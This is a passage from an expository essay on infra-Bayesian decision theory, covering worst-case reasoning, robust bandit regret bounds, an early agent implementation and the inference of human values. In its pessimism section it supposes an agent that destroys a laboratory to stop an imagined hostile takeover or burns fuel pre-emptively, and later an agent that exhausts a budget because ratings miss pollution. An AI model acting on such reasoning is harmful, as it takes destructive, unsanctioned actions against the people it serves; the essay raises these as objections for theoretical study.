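Kosoy and Appel solve this with the "Nirvana trick", a rule that gives the agent an infinite return if it ever acts against the prediction. Murphy minimizes the return, so it never picks a wrong prediction. That leaves only the worlds where the prediction is correct, so the agent takes only the closed box. The agent never observes anything that contradicts the rule, because a reliable predictor is never wrong. Kosoy later found a less artificial version, described on AXRP, in which a wrong prediction is followed by an empty set of distributions.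 An empty set represents an impossible event, and the minimum over it is infinite by convention.

The trick fails if the agent never gets a chance to prove the prediction wrong. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in one box only if it expects that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the $1,000 in the other. Murphy can choose the prediction that the agent would take both, and the agent then sees an empty box. Because the agent never sees a full box, the prediction is never tested, so no infinite return follows and the guarantee is at most $1,000. Kosoy's condition for avoiding this problem is that the outcome must not depend on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of occurring.

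### The pessimism objection

People new to infra-Bayesianism often object that nobody should plan for the worst case. You might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but that is no reason to choose your actions now by how well they would turn out if you had one. Another version of the objection concerns an agent that understands everything in a physics laboratory except one particle. If the agent assumes that the particle behaves as harmfully as possible, and the particle's data pass through an insecure computer, it may conclude that a hostile intelligence is about to take over the computer, and it may destroy the laboratory to prevent this.

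An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over hypotheses and uses maximin only within each one. For example, a hypothesis can limit the chance of a stroke in the next minute to one in a million, and Murphy can't raise the chance above that limit. The agent also maximizes its worst expected return, not its return in the worst possible event. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the risk of a stroke under this hypothesis therefore lowers the value of any plan by at most a millionth.

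A related reply is that the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn. Suppose Murphy picks the bias of a coin once, before the first flip. Past flips are then evidence about future ones, so an agent that bets on the flips can learn the bias and profit from it. If Murphy can pick a new bias for every flip, past flips reveal nothing about later ones, and no strategy can guarantee a profit. An agent with both hypotheses in its prior can make small bets and stop if it keeps losing. How quickly such agents learn depends on the class of hypotheses.

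A hypothesis under which every plan has the same lower expectation doesn't affect the choice, because it adds the same amount to every plan's total. After an observation, a weighted mixture also changes the weights. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by how much the lower expectation under that hypothesis would rise if the return in every case consistent with the observation were 1 instead of 0. For an ordinary probability distribution, this difference is the probability of the observation, as in Bayes' rule. If the difference is zero, the hypothesis drops out of the mixture.

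The discussion below Kosoy and Appel's introduction tested these replies on a gambler choosing among several slot machines, who could be killed at any time by a meteor crashing through the ceiling. Suppose the gambler assigns 95% probability to the machines working normally and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything could happen, including the meteor. Under the second hypothesis every machine has a lower expectation of 0, so the gambler picks the same machine as someone who had never thought of meteors. The possibility of a meteor that made everything wonderful forever wouldn't change the choice either.

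A commenter pointed out that a meteor doesn't make everything worthless, since there may still be time for "tearful goodbyes". Suppose playing the best machine is worth 1 without a meteor and 0 with one, and saying goodbye is worth 0.1 in either case.

| How the gambler represents the danger | Value of playing | Value of goodbyes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knightian mixture of "meteor" and "no meteor" | 0 | 0.1 | Goodbyes |
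| 95% normal, 5% anything could happen | 0.95 | 0.1 | Play |
| 5% normal, 95% anything could happen | 0.05 | 0.1 | Goodbyes |

With a weighted mixture, the gambler says goodbye only if the weight on the second hypothesis is above 90%. At 5%, the gambler would still take a small precaution, such as a quick call to their parents. If the call is worth 0.1 under the second hypothesis, it is worth making as long as it lowers the return from playing by less than about 0.005. That seems sensible. But with a Knightian mixture the objection is correct, and the gambler spends every evening saying goodbye. A participant who defended the theory in the discussion agreed with this.

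The defence therefore relies on giving the meteor hypothesis a small weight. An agent that could not justify any particular weight would be back in the first row, though Knightian uncertainty was supposed to handle such cases. Infra-Bayesianism lets a designer avoid assigning probabilities to the details of what might go wrong, but the designer must still assign a probability to something going wrong.

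Giving a hypothesis a small weight also protects the agent only if ordinary choices change the return enough. Kosoy and Appel scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so a hypothesis with a weight of 5% can change the comparison between two plans by at most 0.05. But if 0 stands for a catastrophe, the returns from ordinary choices may differ by only 0.01. Reducing the harm under the 5% hypothesis could then easily outweigh those differences. The same discussion considered a hypothesis under which the possible harm grows with the amount of available energy, which gives the agent a reason to burn fuel so that nothing can use it against the agent. Whether the agent burns the fuel depends on the weight of the hypothesis and on how much useful energy would be wasted.

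The hypothesis that anything could happen covers meteors and dangers nobody has thought of, so it is the only hypothesis in the gambler's prior that can't be false. Without the goodbyes, it is also the only one that doesn't affect what the gambler does. To get useful advice about an unforeseen danger, the gambler would need a hypothesis narrow enough for some plans to do better than others, and that hypothesis could be false.

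## What infra-Bayesian agents can learn and what caution costs them

Useful hypotheses can be false, so an infra-Bayesian agent needs a list of hypotheses and a way to learn from experience which ones it can rely on. The simplest setting for studying this is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees the result.

### Robust bandits

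Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, adapted the problem to credal sets. In the resulting robust bandit, a hypothesis h gives every arm x a credal set h(x), which contains all the distributions over outcomes that the arm might have. An imaginary adversary picks one hypothesis from a known class and keeps it secret. Each of T rounds then follows the same steps, which Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, set out as follows:

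1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks a distribution from the true hypothesis's credal set for x.
3. Chance produces an outcome y from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner gets the reward r(x, y), where r is a function it knows.

The adversary can pick a different distribution every round and can base the choice on everything that has happened so far. Under a hypothesis h, an arm's guaranteed value is its lowest expected reward,

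v_h(x) = min over P in h(x) of E_P[r(x, y)],

and V_h is the highest guaranteed value of any arm. If V* is this highest value under the true hypothesis, then

regret = T × V* − (expected total reward).

Regret therefore measures how far the learner falls short of an agent that knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero.

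Kosoy's example is a city that sets its traffic lights once a day. Residents drive to the beach or to the cinema, and the two routes cross the same main road at different junctions. The expected number of leisure trips and the expected traffic on the main road are constant but unknown. How residents divide between beach and cinema may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves, in ways nobody can model. Each hypothesis specifies the two expected values but not how residents divide. If one junction has a longer red light, in the worst case everyone drives through it, so the city gets the best guarantee by timing both junctions alike. It only has to learn how leisure traffic compares with traffic on the main road.

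The world still has to fit at least one hypothesis in the class, which is a weaker form of realizability. If residents make more trips in total whenever the lights improve, every hypothesis with a fixed total is false and the regret bound no longer applies. Adding the hypothesis that anything could happen doesn't help, because its guaranteed value is the lowest possible reward. The learner must also be able to compute its reward from what it observes, an assumption that is harder to defend when the reward represents people's values.

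Several hypotheses can be true at once. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that a learner with low regret under every hypothesis will roughly match or exceed, on average, the highest value guaranteed by any true one. Suppose the class includes "this arm yields at least 0.4" and "this arm yields at least 0.7", and both are true. The learner will then average about 0.7 or more. A learner that plans for the worst can therefore still do better in a benign world, as long as some hypothesis in the class describes what makes it benign.

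### An easier benchmark than hindsight

When researchers assume nothing about the environment, they usually compare a learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight. This standard can be very demanding. Suppose each round consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the learner is guaranteed only that every sequence of choices earns a reward of at least 0.3. An adversary has secretly set the reward to 1 for one sequence and 0.3 for the rest. There are about a million sequences, so a learner that sees only its rewards needs about half a million rounds on average to find the best one. Until then, its regret is 0.7 a round against the best sequence and zero against the guaranteed reward of 0.3.

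*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) proves a result of this kind for tasks with several steps per episode. For any algorithm, there is a sequence of environments with H steps, about H states and a handful of actions in which regret against the best policy in hindsight, after K episodes, is at least of order

min(√(2^H × K), K).

Regret therefore grows in proportion to K until K reaches about 2^H. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) shows that the problem remains even if the opponent chooses from a limited number of policies, as long as the learner sees the opponent's actions but not the policies behind them.

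Competing with the guaranteed value avoids this difficulty, because the learner doesn't have to discover patterns in what the adversary happens to do. Kosoy says that making weaker assumptions means accepting a weaker notion of regret. In the example, a learner incurs no regret of this kind for never looking for the sequence worth 1.

### How fast regret grows

Kosoy's algorithm repeatedly assumes the most favourable hypothesis that still fits the data, and plays the arm with the best guarantee under it, assuming the worst about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. If rewards meet the guarantee, the learner loses little. If they fall short, it has evidence against that hypothesis and can discard a large part of the hypothesis class.

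Kosoy proves that regret then grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, when each hypothesis in the class is a set of linear equations about the average outcome, as in the traffic example. After a million rounds, √T is 1,000, which is a thousandth of a unit per round before multiplying by a constant that depends on the class. If the gap between rival hypotheses is clear enough, regret grows only as the logarithm of T.

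The constant can be large. It grows with the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis. It also grows when the set of allowed average outcomes is close to only touching the edge of what is possible, because a small error in the learned equations can then change the worst case a lot. Kosoy's lower bounds show that some dependence on both is unavoidable.

The restriction to equations matters, because a designer would often rather write an inequality, such as "this plan does at most so much damage". In a limiting case of one of Kosoy's lower bounds, outcomes are points in a ball with D dimensions, and each hypothesis limits how far the outcome can go in one unknown direction. Only a few arms benefit from this limit, and the outcomes of the others reveal little about which arms those are. Regret then grows at least as fast as

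T^((D − 3)/(D − 1)),

which is T^0.9 for D = 21. At that rate, the average loss per round halves only when the number of rounds grows about a thousandfold.

Appel and Kosoy developed a more general test of which classes a learner can learn. It uses a coefficient that measures how much regret the learner must risk under hypotheses that its next observation would barely distinguish from its current beliefs, with a limit on how large that difference can be. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of the limit, and the learner can estimate well enough, then regret grows no faster than T raised to some fixed power less than 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of the limit, no algorithm can achieve such a rate.

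Their estimates come from an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that makes money if it is true and the market's forecasts fall outside its credal set. The algorithm chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning, and the forecasts must eventually fit every true hypothesis. Another bettor makes money whenever rewards fall short of the forecast. This bettor is needed because a forecast can fit a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, if an arm always pays 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 fits the true hypothesis that the arm pays at least 0.7.

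With this method, the bound for linear robust bandits grows in proportion to the dimension of the class rather than to its square. Appel and Kosoy also bound regret in reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. Regret over T episodes is at most of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithms, while the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Their proof uses hypotheses that are inequalities, so inequalities don't always prevent learning. But neither this work nor Kosoy's thesis provides an algorithm that a computer could run in a reasonable time.

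### The ellipsoid learner

Kosoy and Pathak found a case where such an algorithm exists. In it, arms are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. The equations must stay a minimum distance from the grazing positions that make the constant large.

In such a world, the possible pairs of an arm and its average outcome lie on a flat surface whose position the learner doesn't know. Without noise, each unfamiliar observation would reveal one new direction of the surface. Because outcomes are noisy, the learner instead keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that covers the directions it has seen.

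For each arm, the learner assumes the adversary can produce exactly the outcomes inside the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is tiny at first, so it may contain no possible outcomes for some arm. If so, the learner picks that arm. Otherwise it picks the arm whose worst outcome inside the ellipsoid gives the highest reward. It plays the chosen arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner stretches the ellipsoid to include it.

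Each stretch increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about log n of them, and each costs at most one block's worth of reward. In every other block, the average outcome is one that the learner had allowed for, so its average reward falls short of V* by at most about 1/√n. Total regret is therefore about

n log n + T/√n.

Ignoring logarithms, this is smallest when n is T^(2/3), and regret is then also about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, the blocks are 10,000 rounds long and regret is on the order of 10,000. The learner may never discover harms that the adversary could cause but doesn't, and it doesn't need to, because they don't reduce its reward.

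An improved version treats every outcome as possible but adds a penalty for those far from the ellipsoid. It updates as soon as the running average has strayed too far for the number of rounds played, rather than waiting for a block to end. This reduces regret to about √T, or on the order of 1,000 in the same example. Kosoy and Pathak credit the AI model GPT-6 Astra with the improvement. No algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and have a lower bound of order √T.

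The difficult computation is choosing the arm, which requires finding the arm with the largest minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use Sion's minimax theorem to rewrite the minimum as a maximum, which leaves a single maximization with a fixed number of quadratic constraints. A known method solves this in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a power of the problem's size.

### Small changes that make learning intractable

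Many natural extensions of this case are too hard. Kosoy and Pathak prove this for outcomes that form a simplex (the set of all ways to assign probabilities to a finite list of results), for arms that form a polytope, such as a cube, and for equations in which the arm can change the coefficients of the outcome. In each case, a polynomial-time learner with low regret would provide fast randomized algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Complexity theorists consider it very unlikely that such algorithms exist.

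The proof for the cube starts from a well-known hard problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible running between them. Each corner of the cube represents one division, with 1 or −1 for each point. Kosoy and Pathak construct a hypothesis under which, if the best division cuts k of the network's m links, the best guaranteed value is

V = −√(1 − k/(4m²)).

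Anyone who can find the best arm can therefore find the best division. A fast learner would find the best arm if it played against a simulated adversary that always chose a nearly worst outcome, because it could keep its regret low only by playing nearly optimal arms.

In these proofs, the best arm is hard to find even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class in which learning is hard even though anyone who knows the true hypothesis can find the best arm quickly.

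These results concern how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. The budget problem takes only a few lines to solve, even though its attainable outcomes form a triangle, which is a polytope. A 50-dimensional cube, by contrast, has only 100 faces but about 10¹⁵ corners. A short list of arms avoids this difficulty, because Exp3, an existing algorithm for adversarial bandits, has regret of about √(KT) for K arms.

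### The first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for problems with a finite number of outcomes and no lasting state. The agent stores its beliefs as a finite list of affine measures, compares a set of candidate policies at every step, and follows the one with the highest lower expectation.

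As a check, the team gave the agent a single affine measure, which leaves no Knightian uncertainty. In four two-armed bandits, its behaviour and regret matched those of a Bayesian agent exactly. The team also tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and up to $10 in the closed one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box yields 10α on average and taking both yields 11 − 10α, so taking only the closed box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent consistently made the better choice. It had nothing to learn in this problem because it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

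Another test had two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent knew only these ranges. It always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4 instead of 0.3, and it would have kept doing so however often the first arm gave more. The team defends this as correct under Knightian uncertainty, because an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent switches.

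The defence works for a single round but is too strong for a long run. Exp3 gets nearly as much reward as the better arm in hindsight, whatever the adversary does. Since the second arm never yields less than 0.4, an agent using Exp3 would average at least 0.4 minus a shortfall that shrinks to zero, and it would also benefit if the first arm kept yielding more. Over a million rounds, the total shortfall would be a few thousand at most. An agent that never switched from the second arm would miss out on 300,000 if the first arm always yielded 0.7 and the second 0.4. The infra-Bayesian agent can't adapt because the two ranges are its only hypothesis. If its class also contained the hypothesis that the first arm yields at least 0.6, and this was true, the agent would need to average nearly 0.6 to have low regret.

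Each Bayesian agent in this test was certain of one corner of the allowed ranges. One that always pulls the first arm can lose up to 0.5 a round compared with the better arm, while the infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 0.3. But the result depends on those extreme priors. The team acknowledges that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the ranges would also have chosen the second arm.

### A trap in the better arm

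In the remaining experiment, the agent does learn. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a chance of losing 1,000. A safe world has no such risk. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is the 0.7 arm, and has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky.

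The Bayesian agents instead start with a probability of either 99% or 1% that the world is risky. The greedy ones always pick the arm with the highest expected reward. The others use Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acting as if it were true.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
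|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | – | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | – | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

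In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than the Bayesians with a badly wrong prior. It did exactly as well as the greedy Bayesian with the right prior, even though it had no prior for the risky world. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian.

These figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of catastrophe per trapped pull. A trapped pull then adds 9.6 to regret on average, while avoiding the better arm in a safe world adds 0.4 per round. A median regret of 9.6 therefore corresponds to a single trapped pull. A median of 39.6 corresponds to choosing the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds, so the agent avoided the better arm even though it had learned which arm gave higher rewards.

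On the same figures, a greedy Bayesian that knows which arm gives more reward will avoid that arm if the probability of a risky world is above 4%, because 0.04 × 9.6 equals 0.96 × 0.4. A prior of 5% should therefore have been enough to make it cautious in the mostly risky worlds, even though that prior would have been wrong by 94 percentage points. The Bayesians failed because their prior of 1% was below this threshold, and a designer who knew the size of the possible loss could have seen that 1% was a dangerous guess.

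The medians also exaggerate the disadvantage of caution, because they don't reflect rare catastrophes. When 1% of worlds are risky, an agent that always pulls the better arm has a regret of 960 in those worlds and none in the others, for an average of 9.6. An agent that always avoids that arm has a regret of 40 in the safe worlds, for an average of 39.6. The cautious agent's average regret is about four times as high, but it becomes the lower of the two once more than 4% of worlds are risky.

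More time would not make the agent less cautious. A trapped arm has a 37% chance of causing no catastrophe in 100 pulls, so even a long safe record is weak evidence that an arm is safe. An agent that avoids the arm gets no evidence about it at all, as happened with u3 in the budget problem.

Tests this small can confirm that the software follows the theory and measure what the agent loses by being cautious. They can't show how an infra-Bayesian agent performs in an environment that its hypotheses leave out, because the true environment was always one that the agent had allowed for. The Bayesian agents in the trap experiment also had the right hypothesis, but gave it too little weight. The team acknowledges that the infra-Bayesian agent can handle only small sets of hypotheses and that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A harder test would put the trap in the arm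 with the lower reward, a possibility that none of the agent's hypotheses allows, so that its caution would lead it into the trap.

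## Applying infra-Bayesian reasoning to uncertain values

The agents in these experiments always knew how to score an outcome once they had seen it, as the theory assumes. A designer who is unsure about values can't give an agent that knowledge.

### Making the value function part of the world

The designer can instead make the value function part of the state of the world, as in the earlier extension of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' criterion. Each hypothesis is then a credal set C of distributions over pairs (y, u), where y is a course of events that the agent partly observes and u is a value function that it never observes. The agent picks the plan with the highest lower expectation,

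min over P in C of E_P[u(y)].

The decision rule needs no other change, but learning becomes much harder. A learner in a robust bandit discards a hypothesis when its rewards fall short of the guaranteed value. If the value function is hidden, the learner can't tell whether its rewards have fallen short.

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of the research programme to which infra-Bayesianism belongs, lists hidden rewards among its open problems. An agent may care about things it never observes, such as how many people suffer from malaria. The obvious workaround is to average the utility function over everything the agent can't see, but Kosoy objects that a guarantee about this average, which mixes several possible universes, is not a guarantee about the universe the agent is in. The closest existing theory, partial monitoring, covers learners whose observations need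 not reveal their reward. It classifies such problems by the regret a learner can achieve, but only when actions have no lasting effects. Kosoy and Pathak point out that it also compares the learner with the best action for the true environment, not with a guaranteed value.

The designer also has to decide whether values can vary with events. Suppose the whole budget of 10 must go to one good, and the planner tosses a fair coin to choose it. If Murphy must choose the value function independently of the toss, the plan has an expected score of 10 under both u1 and u2. But if the credal set contains every joint distribution of coin and value function, Murphy can make u2 correct whenever the money goes to a, and u1 whenever it goes to b. The plan's expected score is then only 5. Few people believe that a coin toss affects what is worth having, but the larger, seemingly more cautious set allows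 for it.

### When no observation bears on values

Suppose the agent knows how likely each course of events is under each plan, and has no idea which member of the admissible value set is correct. Its credal set combines the known distribution of events with every possible distribution m over the members, independently of events. The lower expectation is

min over m of Σ m(u) E[u(y)] = min over u of E[u(y)],

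because a weighted average of the members' scores is never below the lowest one. This is maximin over the admissible value set.

No observation can shrink that set. Any event the agent sees has the same probability under every member, so conditioning on it leaves m unchanged. If the designer put u3 in the set at the start, it stays there however much the agent learns about prices and the weather.

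The offsets in the infra-Bayesian update can still change what the agent does. Suppose the planner controls the budget of 10 only if a coin lands heads. On tails, an existing contract sends everything to a, which scores 15 under u1 and 5 under u2.

| Choice after heads | Score after heads, u1 and u2 | Average over both tosses, u1 and u2 |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 10 and 10 | 12.5 and 7.5 |
| Everything on b | 5 and 15 | 10 and 10 |

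Before the toss, putting everything on b after heads guarantees 10 rather than 7.5. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps to this plan after the coin lands heads, while an agent that applied maximin again at that point would choose the even split. The infra-Bayesian agent is making up for a loss under u2 that never happened. If u1 is correct, people get 5 when they could have had 10.

On AXRP, Kosoy defends similar behaviour with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays a million dollars, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100. Being willing to pay is worth $499,950 on average, so a person would want to commit to paying before the toss. The argument is weaker for the budget, because only one of u1 and u2 is correct, and under u1 the commitment lowers the average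 from 12.5 to 10.

### When hypotheses cover only familiar outcomes

An observation bears on values only if some hypothesis connects the two, for example by equating people's average rating of an outcome with its value. Suppose people have rated even splits with totals s up to 4 often enough to establish that the value of such a split is s − 0.05s². For larger totals, the hypothesis allows any value between −100 and 100. The budget is 40.

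Murphy gives every total above 4 a value of −100, so the agent spends 4, which is worth 3.2. This is 1.8 less than the best attainable value, but maximin over u1 and u2 would have led the agent to spend everything, for a value of −40. The agent stays at the edge of what people have tested, much like a policy trained against rewards that can be arbitrarily bad outside the reference policy's support. Any lower limit below 3.2 would lead to the same choice.

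The limit matters a great deal once the agent weighs this hypothesis against a bolder one. Suppose that under a second hypothesis the formula holds at every total, so that spending 10 is worth 5. If −L is the lowest value the cautious hypothesis allows, the agent moves from 4 to 10 only when the weight on that hypothesis is below

1.8 / (5 + L).

This is 1.7% for L = 100 and 0.18% for L = 1,000. Both hypotheses predict the same ratings for totals up to 4, so those ratings can't help the agent choose between them. Whether the agent goes any further therefore depends on the designer's choice of L and the starting weights.

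A more informative hypothesis can restrict unfamiliar values without specifying them. Limiting how fast value can change is not enough. If each further unit of spending can change the value by at most 1 in either direction, the worst case still falls beyond 4, and the agent stays there. A limit on how fast the benefit of spending can shrink does more. At a total of 4, value is rising at a rate of 0.6 per unit. Suppose this rate can fall by at most 0.2 for each further unit, which is twice as fast as it has fallen so far. Spending d more is then worth at least

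3.2 + 0.6d − 0.1d²,

which is highest at d = 3. The agent spends 7, with a guarantee of 4.1 and an actual value of 4.55. If people then rate totals up to 7, the agent can repeat the calculation from there and go to 8.5, then 9.25, halving the remaining distance to the best total each time.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a general approach of this kind for avoiding irreversible mistakes, called the expanding safety envelope. The agent starts with actions it knows to be safe, and taking them may reveal other safe actions. Kosoy notes that with a rich prior the agent can at best find safe actions approximately.

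The wider guarantee holds only if the hypothesis is true. If, contrary to the hypothesis, a treatment plant overflows at a total of 5 and each unit beyond that does 4 more units of harm, spending 7 is worth −3.45 instead of the guaranteed 4.1.

Whether a plan counts as familiar also depends on what the designer records about its outcome. Suppose a plan spends 4 with a new supplier who poisons a river. If the record contains only spending totals, the plan looks like a tested one, so Murphy can't assign it a low value. But if the designer records everything, no plan exactly matches a tested one, so every plan has a worst value of −100 and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

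### Values attached to computations

Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) defines values over computations, so that physics matters only through the computations that the universe runs. This addresses a problem with defining values over physical states. A machine built to make paperclips might discover that the best theory of physics describes quantum fields and doesn't mention paperclips. If its values are defined over physical states, it needs a new translation for every theory it considers. For a machine that cares about diamonds, the relevant computations would be simulations of the physics that defines a diamond.

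This requires a test for whether the universe is running a given program. Each hypothesis is a set of possible joint beliefs about physical states and program outputs. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether a program outputs 0 or 1. Under one hypothesis, a lamp is lit exactly when the output is 1. The lamp then shows what the output is, so the universe must be running the program. Under another hypothesis, the lamp may be on or off whatever the output, so the universe need not be running it. The test needs Knightian uncertainty about the output, because with a single probability distribution, more or less every program counts as running.

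Because the test can establish that a program must be running but never that it isn't, Murphy could assume that any computation the agent dislikes is running, whatever the agent does. The original theory avoids this with a monotonicity principle, which restricts values so that running more computations can never make things worse.

In the comments, Kosoy illustrates the restriction with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent must rank having neither experience as worst and having both as best, so death is the worst thing that can happen to it. More generally, destroying the universe is always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world can never be bad overall, even if that world contains only suffering.

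Requiring monotonicity of every value in an admissible set excludes the values of anyone who thinks some lives are worse than no life at all. A reader asked how the framework could then model people, and Kosoy replied, "The short answer is, I don't know." A review about a year later called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the requirement with new definitions, so the theory can express values it previously ruled out. Finding out which values a person holds is a separate problem.

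### Inferring a user's values

Kosoy's proposal for that problem is Physicalist Superimitation, since renamed computational superimitation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sets it out as a procedure that an AI system would apply to each hypothesis in its prior:

1. Find all the agents that exist if the hypothesis is true.
2. Identify the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
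3. Infer the user's utility function.

The system then picks the policy with the highest expected utility, where the utility under each hypothesis is that of the user it describes. This averages over the possible users, so it does not protect the one who fares worst. Kosoy doubts that averaging is the best way to combine their utilities and suggests adding a bargaining step, with the averaged policy as the fallback if bargaining fails.

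The system would identify the user as the agent with which it had a short, tight loop of cause and effect when it was first switched on, such as a person in the same room reading its output. It would serve the values the user had before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing the user's values later.

The third step is to find a utility function that the user pursues well and that is simple compared with the user's behaviour. The simplicity requirement excludes the trivial answer, a function that rewards exactly what the user does, because describing that function takes about as much information as describing the behaviour.

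Kosoy conjectured that, for an ideal agent with a known prior, this approach would leave the utility function essentially unique. A reader questioned this in the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, and Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". The agent's behaviour is still optimal if its utility function is changed to zero after some action it never takes. Other versions of the conjecture may hold. But this counterexample is serious for a designer, because a more capable system would be useful largely for doing things its user never could. The user's behaviour gives the least evidence about how good the results of those things would be by the user's own values.

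Kosoy expects that a system could infer a user's utility function more or less perfectly only if the user already acted perfectly, and such a user would need no help. With a real user, errors in the inferred function might cancel the benefit of optimizing it better. The proposed remedy is to give the system more computing power than the user has, so that it can pursue the user's goals with better information about the results of computations.

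The definitions of physicalism are mathematical, but the protocol as a whole was still informal in 2023. Kosoy planned to develop a toy model with unrealistic assumptions next, and then a more realistic one. A funding proposal for Kosoy's research group, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, describes the protocol as one candidate that researchers might eventually prove safe.

### Must there be a true value function to find?

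All of this assumes that the user has a utility function. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski questions whether one exists and whether it would be among the learner's hypotheses. If it exists but isn't among them, he sees no clear guarantee about how well a Bayesian learner would perform. If it doesn't exist, it is unclear how to even ask how well the learner did.

He therefore looks for guarantees that don't depend on realizability. One is calibration, which means that nobody could improve the learner's estimates by adjusting them based only on their size. If plans that score 10 keep turning out to be worth 8, a calibrated learner learns to score them 8. This corrects consistent overestimates but not extremal Goodhart, because the learner rarely encounters extreme scores. In the budget problem, experience with totals up to 4 would correct a score of 4 to 3.2 but wouldn't change the score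 of 40 for spending everything.

Armstrong agreed in the comments that value learning needs realizability, and replied that his definition of values as the output of a constructive process provides it. The process needs "normative assumptions" that determine how each observation changes the candidate value functions, and a set of candidates large enough to leave nothing out. He added that the process doesn't have to account for every future problem in advance, as long as it produces values under which such a problem would count as one if it arose.

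Demski's intuition was still that a process designed without realizability would be more robust. In practice one may have to do without such an enormous set, and people don't exactly have utility functions. He also said he might not have fully absorbed Armstrong's point about the constructive process.

Armstrong's second point seems right, and it would cover pollution without anyone having to list it. If harm is whatever people would object to once they understood it, then poisoning the river counts as harm. But an optimizer has to predict those objections before it acts, and its hypotheses about them can be wrong, so a missing value becomes a wrong prediction. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses fit well here because they can leave open what the agent can't predict, and the agent then avoids plans whose acceptability depends on it.

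Infra-Bayesian hypotheses also fit well with Demski's doubt about exact utility functions. "Most people would rather have a clean river than a poisoned one" can be true even if people's values are too vague to fit a single formula. If a hypothesis is true under every reasonable way of making those values precise, its guarantee holds under each of them.

### What the designer still has to get right

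A list of value functions protects people only to the extent that some mixture of the listed functions is close to the endorsed values on every attainable option. A partial description of the endorsed values only has to be true of them, which solves the part of the problem caused by having to write them down exactly.

A designer can misspecify the description in the same two ways as a set. One who never thought of pollution could easily write "value depends only on a and b, and more of each is better". This description leaves almost everything about values open, but it is false. Every function that fits it ranks spending more on both goods above spending less, so a maximin agent still spends the whole budget. A designer who worries about such mistakes can weaken the description until it is certainly true, but eventually it allows functions like u3, and the agent spends nothing.

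The theory doesn't address whether people's feedback expresses their values. Suppose people rating totals up to 4 don't notice the pollution, and give each total s a rating of s. The rate of improvement then appears to be 1 per unit everywhere. With the same limit of 0.2 on how fast that rate can fall, the agent calculates that it can safely spend 5 more. If people keep missing the pollution, the agent adds 5 at each step until it has spent all 40. The ratings are then excellent, but the endorsed value is −40.
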